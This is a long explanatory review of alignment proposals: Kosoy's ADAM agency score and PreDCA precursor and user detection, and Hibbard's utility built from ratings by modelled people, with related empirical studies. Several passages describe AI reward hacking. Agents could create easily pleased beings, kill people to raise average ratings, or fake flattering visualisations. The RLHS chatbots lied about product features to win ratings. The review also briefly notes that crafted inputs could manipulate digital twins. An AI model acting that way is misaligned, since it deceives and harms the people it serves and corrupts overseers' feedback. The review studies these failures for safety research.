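A program scores high only if its behaviour is complicated and a simple goal accounts for it. With the simplicity prior, no program can score more than its own length in bits, because a policy drawn at random from that prior has at least the program's own probability of doing as well. The thermostat's rule is short and its goal is about as long, so it scores close to zero. A random string of choices is long, but no simple goal fits it, so it should also score close to zero.

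### Adding beliefs

Suppose the person puts on a jumper because they wrongly think the heater is broken. In a world where the heater works, this does little for their comfort, and it would lower their score. Kosoy's 2023 variant, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), therefore looks for beliefs as well as a goal:

ADAM score = length of the shortest policy that does at least as well − K(U, M)

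Here M is the agent's beliefs, expressed as a prior over environments, and "at least as well" means as measured by the utility function U under those beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of U and M together. The measure again uses the combination of U and M that gives the highest score. Because the description includes the beliefs, an analyst who explains every odd action with an equally odd belief makes the description longer, which lowers the score.

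ADAM also uses the shortest policy that does as well, whereas the earlier version used the total probability of all such policies. In the invented example, each of the person's 16 policies took 17 bits, so the person would score 17 − 5 = 12 instead of 8 if describing their beliefs took no bits. The stone would still score 0. Kosoy has left open whether the two versions always agree to within a fixed number of bits.

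Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated programs will have low ADAM scores on average, so that high scores won't occur by chance. She also asks how agentic a simple machine can be. The score of a machine with n internal states can grow no faster than n log n, but she doesn't know whether any machine comes close to that limit. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest description of something. The grid experiments of Orseau and MacDermott and their colleagues therefore support the general idea but don't test Kosoy's formula.

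### Short programs that plan

A reader of Kosoy's 2023 article pointed out an awkward consequence of the limit on scores. A program that tries every plan, predicts the results and picks the best one can be very powerful but also very short.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planning procedure takes 300 bits, its goal 100 bits, and its time limit 20 bits. The whole program is 420 bits long, so its score for that goal is at most 420 − 100 = 320. Raising the time limit would make it a much better planner but add only a few bits, since even an enormous number can have a short description. A muddled person whose policy takes millions of bits could score far higher, although the planner pursues its goal much more effectively.

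Kosoy replied that this was an important point and one she already knew well, which is why she expects the version with unlimited computing to serve only as a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that accounts for computing time. Working out how to win at chess takes far more computing than checking who has won, so a policy that wins would count as complex even if its code were short.

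Orseau and colleagues had already encountered the same problem. If devices can be any program, some of them contain a planner, so any agent can be described as a device no longer than that planner plus the agent's goal. They suggested a prior that also penalises slow programs. But their test doesn't penalise agents for planning, so a penalty on slow devices could make nearly everything look like an agent. They proposed to compensate by doubling the penalty on the length of goals, which seems arbitrary.

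The weight given to a step of computing, relative to a bit of length, is therefore an important choice. If each doubling of the running time counted as one bit, a planner that ran for 2⁸⁰ steps, about a million billion billion, would gain only 80 bits. Kosoy's protocol needs a weighting under which powerful planners and people both score well above thermostats, and no one has yet shown that a single weighting achieves this.

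### Looking inside a language model

The researchers already knew the grid-world agents' goals and abilities. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose workings nobody had designed in detail. They gave a text map of a grid to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open spaces to mazes.

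The model chose a best move about 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A measure based only on the goal in the instructions would treat these moves as noise.

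They then tested whether the language model's other mistakes came from not pursuing the goal or from a wrong picture of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the language model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but its reconstruction of the walls was imprecise.

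On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best moves on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 per cent were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's failures came from mistaken beliefs, a possibility ADAM allows for.

But the evidence has gaps. The model's moves matched the real grid about 87 per cent of the time and the reconstructed one 82.5 per cent, so the reconstruction is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model used. Arghal and colleagues also tested whether altering the model's internal activity would change its moves. Altering a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. Altering all layers at once did affect the moves, but only at the positions that held the grid's text or came just before the model's answer. The probe therefore shows that information about the map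 is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

Another way to separate goals from ability is to measure ability first. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that uses controlled tasks to estimate what a system can do, works out the best result those abilities allow, and checks how close the system comes. This would help avoid mistaking a person's inability to work the heater for not wanting a comfortable room.

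### Whether agency is a fact about the program

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework a researcher has chosen for it. They add that this follows from Dennett's account, in which several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well.

Some of their examples are weak objections. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They conclude that the mouse counts as fully directed towards cheese, because no other behaviour would do better. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every behaviour in this grid a score of zero, which seems right when nothing the mouse does can affect the result. The same goes for a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it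 turns.

Their question about what exactly the mouse wants is harder to answer. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want it now or be content with later. A defender of Kosoy's score can reply that every extra condition makes the goal longer, so a condition is justified only if it explains more of the behaviour. Her score also applies to the whole policy, including how the mouse would respond if offered cream cheese or cheese tomorrow, which a record of a few runs can't show. Some goals will still fit equally well. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the mouse's goals, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether it has any, since all the close candidates give the mouse a high score.

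Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each try to anticipate the other. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use assume a single agent, and the methods that can handle several quickly become impractical as the number of choices grows. People constantly anticipate each other, so any practical version of these measures will face this problem. It makes agency hard to calculate, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether something is an agent.

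They also tried to detect goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals have no distinctive form inside a system, and they cite work on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task rather than the goal. They concede that they may have used the wrong kind of classifier. Either way, the failure counts against inferring goals from a system's internals, whereas Kosoy's score depends only on how a program responds to its inputs.

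Kosoy's ADAM score depends on the choice of programming language, because the language affects how long a description is. Switching languages changes every score by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. If that program takes 500 bits, a lead of 8 bits, like the person's over the stone, could be due to the choice of language, but a lead of a million bits would remain under either one. Agency in this sense is therefore objective for programs that score very high and partly a matter of convention for those near zero, such as thermostats. That would be enough for Kosoy's purpose if people score very high, but nobody has been able to check whether they do.

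Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, without trying to say what each one wants. That may be a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but a second-stage agent can't derive a utility function from it.

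## Choosing which person to serve

An agency score can separate the person in the room from the stone, but a modelled world contains many other agents. They can include strangers, animals, other AIs, the person's ancestors if the model covers the past, and programs that the machine will write. The second stage needs a way to choose whose goals count before it can derive a utility function. Hibbard has the designers list the people, while Kosoy looks for the right person by tracing causes and effects.

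### Hibbard's list

The list in Hibbard's 2012 paper covers every human in the environment at the reference time, when the designers create the second-stage agent. Ancestors, animals and other AIs are left out only because nobody lists them. They can still matter indirectly, since someone who loves their dog will give a low rating to a future in which the dog starves.

Hibbard wants everyone on the list because a powerful AI that served only one person's values would make that person a dictator. The list includes young children, but the agent questions models of their parents or guardians instead.

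The list has to be fixed at the reference time. If it included everyone alive in each possible future, the agent could score well by creating people who are delighted with anything. Suppose ten people rate a future at 0.5 on average. Adding 90 people who rate everything at 1 would raise the average to 0.95 without helping any of the ten.

Deaths create the opposite incentive. Suppose three people rate their futures at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. If the agent dropped people from the list when they died, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list and counts their rating as 0, so the same death lowers the average to about 0.57. He also considered removing people only after they had actually died, just before the agent works out its next action. This would give the agent no motive to kill anyone, but the agent's definition would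 then change its utility function in a way its planning ignores, and he preferred to avoid that inconsistency.

If nobody were ever added to the list, it would eventually contain nobody alive. The 2012 paper raises the question of whether to update it, and Hibbard's book suggests letting the current members decide by consensus who counts as human. They could then admit newborns and any "new beings created by novel means" who deserve a say.

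Hibbard doesn't define consensus. If one objection can block a newcomer, a single person could keep every newborn off the list. If a majority decides, it could vote a minority out, and majorities have often denied that other people were fully human. The first list also determines who votes on the second, so anyone the designers forget, or whom no surrogate has met, depends on the goodwill of those already listed.

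### Agents that could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's protocol can't use a list of names, because it looks for people inside hypotheses that contain only physics and programs. She started instead from the fact that the AI exists because of what certain agents did. Let G be the AI's program, H another agent, and Θ a hypothesis about the universe. Her 2022 definition is:

H is a precursor of G under Θ if there is some policy σ such that, if H followed σ, G would not run.

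"Run" has the meaning that the bridge transform gives it, so the protocol can apply the definition to any hypothesis. Because the definition refers to "some" policy, it doesn't matter whether H ever considered that policy or was at all likely to follow it.

The engineer who wrote the machine's code is a precursor, since they could have deleted it. The operator of the power station that supplies the building is also a precursor, since they could have cut the electricity whenever anyone tried to start the machine. A backup generator wouldn't change this, because the operator's possible policies include wrecking the generator. The engineer's great-grandmother is a precursor too, because if she had never had children, there would have been no engineer and, unless somebody else wrote the same program, no G.

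The great-grandmother is one of eight great-grandparents, and 20 generations back the engineer's family tree has about a million places, although the same people fill many of them. A wolf that could have eaten one of those ancestors also meets the definition if it scores as an agent. Any living stranger who could have travelled to the laboratory with a hammer meets it too. Kosoy recognised that the protocol might otherwise serve every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

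In Kosoy's first version, the AI would sort the precursors into kinds and then serve a combination of the goals of all the human ones. Animals and earlier AIs would count as irrelevant. She also wanted to reject any hypothesis with a hostile precursor, which a later section covers. To recognise the humans, the AI could use each agent's score, the computing resources it seemed to have, a rough model of the human brain, and whatever people knew about other AIs. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building this classifier and thought it would need help from fields outside computer science.

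Precursor detection therefore works better as a first filter than as a way to choose the user. In *PreDCA*, an overview of the protocol, the precursors are the agents that could be the user, and a later step selects a subset that probably contains the user.

### Why the AI's own creations drop out

The filter does exclude one dangerous group, which includes any chatbot the machine could write to be delighted by everything the machine does. If such a chatbot counted as someone to serve, the machine could score very highly by writing it and then doing nothing else.

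The chatbot couldn't have prevented the machine from existing, but Kosoy's protocol excludes it before checking this. The protocol searches a hypothesis for running programs before fixing what the machine will do. Whether the chatbot runs depends on the machine's future output, so the hypothesis doesn't establish that the chatbot runs, and the search doesn't find it. For the same reason, the search doesn't find a child whose parents will meet only if the machine introduces them.

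The search may find a child who will be born next year whatever the machine does, but no policy the child followed could have stopped the machine from starting, so the child isn't a precursor either. Kosoy's definition therefore excludes people born after the machine starts, much as Hibbard's closed list does, but unlike his list it includes the dead.

### When the hypothesis already says the AI gets built

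The definition can also miss the most obvious precursor, the engineer who built the machine. To work out what would happen if the engineer deleted the code, the underlying theory keeps only the possibilities in which the engineer deletes it. This works if the hypothesis leaves the engineer's choice open, but if it specifies that the engineer wrote the code and started the machine, no possibilities are left. The theory then can't show that the machine would fail to run, so the engineer doesn't count as a precursor.

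Kosoy gave two reasons why this might not matter much. First, a hypothesis that fixes the engineer's choice may take many more bits to describe, which would leave it with little weight. Second, the engineer may have decided whether to build the machine by predicting how it would behave. The choice then depends on the machine's policy, which the hypothesis does leave open, so the definition works. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the player to make a certain choice.

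A hypothesis that left the engineer's choice open, without tying it to anything, would give the machine no reason to prefer one action to another. The machine prepares for the worst case, which may be that nobody ever built it, and nothing it does could improve on that. Kosoy expects such a hypothesis to be ruled out in effect.

To fix this, she proposes testing coarser hypotheses as well. A coarsening allows everything the original hypothesis allows, and more. For example, "the engineer presses start and the machine runs" can be coarsened to "the engineer may or may not press start, and the machine runs only if they do". The coarser hypothesis includes a case where the engineer doesn't press start. The machine doesn't run in that case, so the engineer now counts as a precursor.

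Kosoy allows only coarsenings that are not much longer than the original. Without this limit, anybody could become a precursor. For example, one could write "either everything happens as in the original, or a man in Lima whistles and the machine never starts". This allows everything the original allows, but now the man in Lima could have prevented the machine by whistling. Linking the whistle to the machine takes extra bits, whereas any sensible account of how the machine works already includes its link to the start button.

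In a later variant, which Kosoy thought might be more elegant, the AI mixes all the coarsenings of a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, and applies the test to the mixture. It isn't clear that this works better. "Anything may happen" is a coarsening of every hypothesis and one of the simplest, so it could outweigh the more informative ones, and under it the engineer's refusal has no particular consequences. Kosoy listed possible major holes in the definition of a precursor among her main worries about the protocol.

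### Finding whoever is closest

To get from millions of precursors to one user, Kosoy added a test of how closely each agent interacts with the AI. The test takes a hypothesis, makes one agent's action random at some moment, and measures how much another agent's later observations reveal about it. The measure is mutual information:

mutual information = uncertainty about the action before the observation − uncertainty after it

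Suppose the machine prints one of 256 characters at random, each equally likely. Identifying the character takes 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256. The user at the desk reads it and has no uncertainty left, so the mutual information is 8 − 0 = 8 bits. A passer-by at the window can see only whether the screen is mostly light or mostly dark. If half the characters make it mostly light and half make it mostly dark, 128 possibilities remain. The passer-by then has 7 bits of uncertainty and has gained 1 bit. A stranger across town still has all 8 bits of uncertainty and has gained no information.

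The action has to be random because a common cause, such as sunset, might otherwise link the screen to the stranger's curtains. A coin toss had to control the lamp in the earlier example for the same reason. The machine randomises only in its calculations about the hypothesis, so the real user doesn't see random characters.

The same test works in the other direction. Suppose each person makes one of eight gestures at random, and the camera has one second to record it. The camera identifies the user's gesture exactly, which gives it 3 bits. For the passer-by, it can see only whether an arm went up, which is true of half the gestures, and the dirty window makes it wrong 11 per cent of the time. A perfect view of the arm would give 1 bit, but the errors reduce this to about half a bit.

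| | Screen to person | Person to camera | Weaker link |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at the desk | 8 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Passer-by at the window | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Stranger across town | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Kosoy describes the two directions as cones, after the light cones of physics. The first contains everything the AI could have affected since it started, and it widens over time. The second contains everything that could have affected the AI by some later time t. An agent in both cones has received something from the AI and sent something back before t. After two seconds, only the user has done this to any great extent. After a day, the user may have phoned the stranger about the AI and reported the answer back to it, which puts the stranger in both cones too.

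As a first approximation, the user is the precursor who enters both cones at the earliest t. But it is hard to decide how much information to require. The user can see every character on the screen, so the threshold in that direction could be close to the maximum, but no camera records every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value when only the user should be in both cones, then picking the agent who stays in both at the highest information threshold. In the example, the user stays in both at thresholds up to 3 bits, and the passer-by only up to half a bit.

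These numbers depend on what counts as the user's actions and observations. The camera may capture most of an action if it is a muscle movement, but very little if it is a pattern of signals at the edge of the brain. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves this boundary to the search for agents, which should identify a program together with its inputs and outputs, but Kosoy doesn't know where the boundary would fall for a real human.

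Precursor detection is still necessary even with a test for closeness. A chatbot running on the machine's own computer could exchange far more with the machine in a second than any person could. If closeness were the only test, the machine could write a new agent and make it the user.

### Causal order without clocks

The test so far relies on times and distances, but the protocol has to work on hypotheses that may not describe these in a familiar way. Kosoy's theory offers a more general account of cause and effect because it treats people as programs. In this theory, one agent affects another when the output of the first agent's program determines the input of the second's. For example, if the machine prints B instead of A, the user's program runs on a different history.

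She also proposed a way to calculate this by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application gives the programs that the physical world runs. The second starts from a chosen group of programs, such as the user's program on each possible history, and replaces the physical world with the facts about which of them run. It then gives the programs whose outputs those facts depend on. If the user sees A only when the machine outputs A, the machine's program will be among them. Kosoy pointed out that if the group contains every program, the result is the list of everything that runs, as it should be. There are two natural ways to carry the result of the first step into the second, and she wasn't sure which was right.

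### One room, one user

By 2023 Kosoy had a simpler picture, in which the AI starts up in a room with one person and, early on, shares a short causal loop only with that person. The same analysis shows when the AI first influenced the user. This timing matters because the protocol takes the user's goals from before that moment.

Choosing the closest agent always selects a user, even in a hypothesis where that agent is far away or another is almost as close. The 2023 specification instead sets a threshold and counts every agent whose loop is tight enough as a user. The AI then discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user.

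Suppose the threshold in the example is 2 bits in each direction. The hypothesis with the person at the desk, the passer-by and the stranger has exactly one user, so the AI keeps it. A hypothesis in which the frames come from a stored table has no user, and the AI discards it however well it fits the data. It also discards a hypothesis in which a colleague sits beside the user and reads the same screen. (A simulator could fake a tight loop, and a later section examines whether the threshold helps against that.)

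The rule is cautious about which hypotheses it keeps, so the real room has to meet strict conditions. If a colleague sits down beside the user in the first minute, the AI will discard the true hypothesis along with the false ones. It will then have to choose its actions using only false hypotheses, in which the colleague doesn't exist, isn't an agent or can't see the screen. The protocol's safety therefore depends on an empty corridor and a locked door.

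The agency score needs its own threshold, since the AI first has to decide which things in the room are agents. A fly on the desk reacts to the screen's flicker, and the camera can pick up its movement, so it may well be in a loop with the machine. If the agency threshold is too low, the fly counts as a second user and the AI discards the true hypothesis. If it is too high, the person may not qualify, leaving no user. If only the fly qualified, the AI would serve the fly. Kosoy warns that a badly set threshold or another agent in the room risks "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a reference to the story in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing the insect inside it. An AI assistant on the user's phone seems more likely than a fly to cause this problem, because its agency score would probably be much higher.

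The test doesn't depend on whether the person in the room ought to be there. If a thief breaks in and starts the machine, the thief has the tight loop. Hibbard's list has a similar weakness, because the designers could list only themselves, but outsiders could at least read the list and object.

### More than one person

Serving one user raises Hibbard's worry about dictators again. The usual reply is that the AI would pursue everything the user cares about, and most people care about others. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* accepts that a user's utility function would probably favour leaving the big decisions to future humanity, but argues that the choice of user would still affect the future in subtler ways. According to the critique, Kosoy doubts that handing these decisions to future people would work and thinks that some fixing of values is inevitable, so she looks for the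 best way to do it. The usual reply seems adequate for a generous and thoughtful user, but it gives other people no protection from a user who isn't, and the tightness of a causal loop is not evidence of a user's character.

The threshold rule would be easy to adapt to a small group. With five people in the room, the AI could discard every hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly five users, but it would then have to combine five utility functions with no common scale. Kosoy suggests Nash bargaining for a similar problem, which arises because different hypotheses may contain different users. This method measures each person's gain from what they would get without an agreement, then picks the option with the largest product of gains. If one option gives two people gains of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.4, the products are 0.06 and 0.16, so the method picks the second. Doubling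 one person's scale would double both products and leave the choice unchanged.

Choosing whom to serve by putting them in a room can't work for humanity as a whole. Kosoy's 2022 version served all the human precursors, so it could in principle cover everyone alive, but it would also have served their ancestors and needed the classifier that nobody knows how to build. She has since speculated that groups may need no special treatment. The AI could instead arrange superrational cooperation, in which agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same decision. The parties would be all the agents who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. This group is close to the precursors and again includes the power-station operator, but the AI would now bargain with its members on the user's behalf.

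## Deriving a utility function by questioning modelled people

Once the second-stage agent has a list of people to serve, it needs to express what they want as a number for every possible course of events. Hibbard has the agent question the people in the model. Equations 9 to 12 in his 2012 paper turn their answers into u₀, the utility function assumed in equation 8.

### Rating recent experience

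Suppose Anna is on the list. The agent runs the model forward to some possible future, stops, and asks the modelled Anna to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. It uses the same channel through which a surrogate talked to the real Anna. The model involves chance, so she may answer differently on different runs. Equation 9 averages her answers:

rating = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here z′ is the history of the model's internal states up to the question, z″ is a continuation in which Anna answers within a time limit, and w(z″) is her answer. Suppose she answers 0.8 in half of the runs and 0.6 in 30 per cent of them, and runs out of time in the other 20 per cent. Her rating is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.725. Dividing by 0.8, the share of runs in which she answers, excludes the runs without an answer. This does no harm if Anna didn't answer because she was in the shower, but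 if she was too distressed to reply, the rating comes out too high.

### Visiting a future

Equation 9 uses answers from the future Anna, whom the agent might have altered to make her easier to please. Hibbard's second version therefore uses answers from Anna as she is at the reference time.

This Anna hasn't lived through the future, so the agent has to show it to her. It runs two copies of the model, one stopped at the reference time and the other at the end of the simulated future. Visualisation software connects them, treating Anna's movements and requests in the first copy as controls and sending her sights and sounds from the second. She explores and then gives a number. Equation 10 averages these numbers as equation 9 does, except that every continuation starts from z₀, a state history that ends at the reference time.

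The agent can't be sure which state Anna was in at the reference time, so equation 11 averages again:

rating = Σ P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) · (rating given z₀)

If there is a 70 per cent chance that she was rested and would give 0.8, and a 30 per cent chance that she was tired and would give 0.5, her rating is 0.71.

### Combining several people's ratings

Equation 12 passes each rating through a function f and averages the results over the n people on the list:

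u₀ = (1/n) · Σ f(rating)

The function has to rise all the way from 0 to 1 but less and less steeply, so that an improvement counts for more when it starts from a low rating. Hibbard doesn't specify a function. The square root works as an example, although its slope is infinite at 0.

| | Anna | Ben | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
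| Future B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The plain averages are equal, but the agent prefers the even outcome. It would be indifferent between future A and one that both people rate at 0.4, so it would give up almost a fifth of the total rating to remove the inequality.

The agent applies f within each possible future, then averages over futures. If a coin toss decides whether Anna or Ben gets the 0.9, each has an expected rating of 0.5. The coin toss still scores 0.63, because one of them will certainly get 0.1.

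In his book, Hibbard presents f as a compromise with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. If the agent followed Rawls strictly and scored each future by its lowest rating, one inconsolable person who rated everything 0 would make all futures equal, and the agent would have no reason to help anybody. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation. In 2019 he called f "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

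It gives a minority only limited protection. Suppose a plan lowers Ben's rating from 0.5 to 0 and raises everyone else's from 0.80 to 0.81. The plan scores higher once 51 other people gain if the ratings are simply averaged, or 127 if their square roots are averaged. In a world of billions, a tiny benefit to most people would still outweigh the ruin of a few, unless f were far steeper near 0. Hibbard thinks the general population is arguably more trustworthy than a set of rules and the few people who interpret them, but he acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

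### What ratings add to rules and surveys

Hibbard wants ratings because people are bad at describing their own values. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. Rules based on such explanations would be unreliable. The experiment also casts doubt on ratings, since preferences that people hold this loosely may depend on how someone presents the choice.

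The agent can ask the modelled people about any future its plans might lead to, including worlds nobody has imagined, whereas a written rule or a survey covers only the situations its writers thought of. The agent also makes the predictions itself, so the modelled people only have to judge the result, while voters also have to work out what a policy will do. Every visit starts from the reference time, so Anna never tires and no visit influences her rating of the next.

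In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested a related idea with ReQueST, a system that learned a model of its environment and then used it to invent behaviour for a user to label as good, neutral or unsafe. It chose behaviour on which its estimates of the user's goals disagreed, and behaviour that it rated highly but might be wrong about. All this happened before the final agent acted. In a navigation task, that agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by earlier methods failed 75 per cent of the time. The users were simulated and knew which states were unsafe, so the experiment is evidence that asking about invented cases can work, but it does not show how well real people would answer.

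### Seeing a future is not living in it

Hibbard lists this among the problems with equation 10. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem: how well people predict their own feelings. For *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening for a week how they would feel the next day. On a 100-point scale, participants overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 to 3 points. But when someone expected a day to be 10 points better than usual, it turned out only about 3 points better. At the start of the week, participants predicted an average of 40 points for negative feelings, and at the end they rated the week at 32.

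*Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports a similar pattern for single events. In one of its studies, 42 people predicted how they would feel if others accepted their offers. Their predictions averaged 7.05, but their actual feelings when it happened averaged 6.35. They also overestimated their reactions to a bad outcome.

People in these studies were right about the direction of their feelings but exaggerated the size. That might be good enough for one person ranking a few futures. Equation 12 needs the sizes as well, because it adds up ratings from different people.

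Larger changes are harder to imagine. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* discusses people who are deciding whether to have a child and try to imagine how being a parent will feel. Under Equation 9, Anna would answer after she had become a parent and knew how it felt. To protect against tampering, Hibbard uses Equation 10, under which she answers beforehand, without that experience.

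His defence is that people can recognise a catastrophe by looking at it. He argues that every sane person would rate human extinction close to the lowest possible score, so the agent won't cause it. This works for a plan that is certain to cause extinction, but the agent maximises expected utility and so will accept some risks. Suppose a plan would permanently raise utility from 0.70 to 0.72 but had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, which has a utility of 0. The agent would choose the plan, because its expected utility is 0.99 × 0.72 ≈ 0.713, which is higher than 0.70.

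### Short visits and who designs them

Anna sees only a short interval at the end of each simulated history, so a warm room may look pleasant to her even if heating it is using up the fuel for next winter. The agent can catch this problem by sending her to that winter as well, since it adds up utility over all future steps, and Hibbard sets the discount γ close to 1 so that distant steps count. The agent is more likely to miss things that are bad only in combination. Anna might see somebody make a promise on one visit and do something apparently harmless on another. She wouldn't know that the second act broke the promise, because she has no memory of the first visit.

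Still, even a partial view of the consequences can make ratings much more reliable. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When shoppers rated the advice on the spot, their ratings rose during training, but the advice came to leave them worse off than if they had bought nothing, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When shoppers saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving their ratings, the advice became more useful. Ratings matched usefulness best when shoppers saw the full outcome.

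These results favour Hibbard's plan to show people a future instead of describing it. But Liang and colleagues' argument requires the simulated outcomes to be independent of what the chatbot tells the shopper. In Hibbard's plan, the second-stage agent supplies the visualisation software, and the agent's utility depends on the ratings. If the agent can revise the software, producing a flattering view of a future may be easier than producing a better world. The designers can prevent this by fixing the software in advance.

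### What the scale has to carry

Only the 0-to-1 range makes Anna's ratings comparable with Ben's. Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding them, but he defends the fixed range as a form of "one person, one vote", since nobody can contribute more than 1 or less than 0.

According to *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, many researchers believe such scales only rank a person's experiences. An 8 is worse pain than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Doctors can use pain scores to follow one patient over time, but they widely recognise the limits of comparing scores between patients. If Hibbard's ratings only give a ranking, the averages in equation 12 have no clear meaning.

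Even if the numbers are meaningful, people don't all get the same influence. Hibbard points out that someone who gives every future the same rating has none. If Anna rates two futures at 0.55 and 0.45 while Ben rates them at 0.2 and 0.8, Ben's preference prevails, even though Anna may just be a more moderate rater. If she learned how the system works, she could gain influence by giving 1 to her favourite future and 0 to all the others.

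The function f gives more weight to people who habitually give low ratings. With the square root, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05. That is the intended effect if the first person has a worse life. If they are equally well off and the first person just rates more harshly, f gives that person more than twice the other's influence for no good reason.

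### How well current models predict a person's judgement

Nobody can build Hibbard's learner, but researchers have built rough equivalents of his modelled people, called digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer as that person would. Some researchers want twins to take part in collective decisions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes models trained to represent absent people while a group looks for consensus. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) covers twins that represent citizens' political preferences, and warns that attackers could use crafted inputs to change a twin's behaviour and thereby the collective result.

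*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of equation 9. The researchers built AI twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers by video and rated how much they liked those strangers from 1 to 7. Each twin read a transcript of its owner's conversation and answered the same question. As in equation 9, the researchers averaged the model's possible answers, weighted by probability.

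The twins' ratings correlated with their owners' at only 0.23 to 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The twins' ratings averaged 4.3 to 4.5, compared with 6.0 for the people. On Hibbard's scale, that would be about 0.55 to 0.58 instead of 0.83. Telling each twin its owner's average past rating raised the twins' average to 5.71, but mostly because they copied the number. When Ye and colleagues gave them somebody else's history, the correlation dropped to almost zero. A small statistical model did better after learning from other conversations how to combine a twin's answers with its owner's past ratings.

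*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar correlation, averaging 0.20 across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins were given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where random answers score 0.629, while models given only facts such as age, education and political party scored 0.746.

Results are better for familiar survey questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and survey answers. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The simulations matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers to a standard social survey. People repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, and always guessing the most common answer would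 have matched 59.3 per cent. But the interviews and survey answers didn't help predict what people did in economic games with real money, where the simulations were no more accurate than guessing the average choice.

This contrast matters for Hibbard because his surrogates mainly collect conversation, which may reveal a person's opinions about politics or religion without showing what they would do when something was at stake.

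Although equation 12 takes an average, errors about individuals may not cancel out, because f makes individual differences important. If a model gives both Anna and Ben a rating of 0.5 for future A, it gets their average right, but the future's score rises from 0.63 to 0.71. The agent then has no reason to prefer future B, because the ratings don't show Ben's misery. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differs from the average. Park and colleagues' simulations had a mild form of this fault. Their answers varied 87 per cent as much as people's did, or 70 per cent when the model had only demographic facts.

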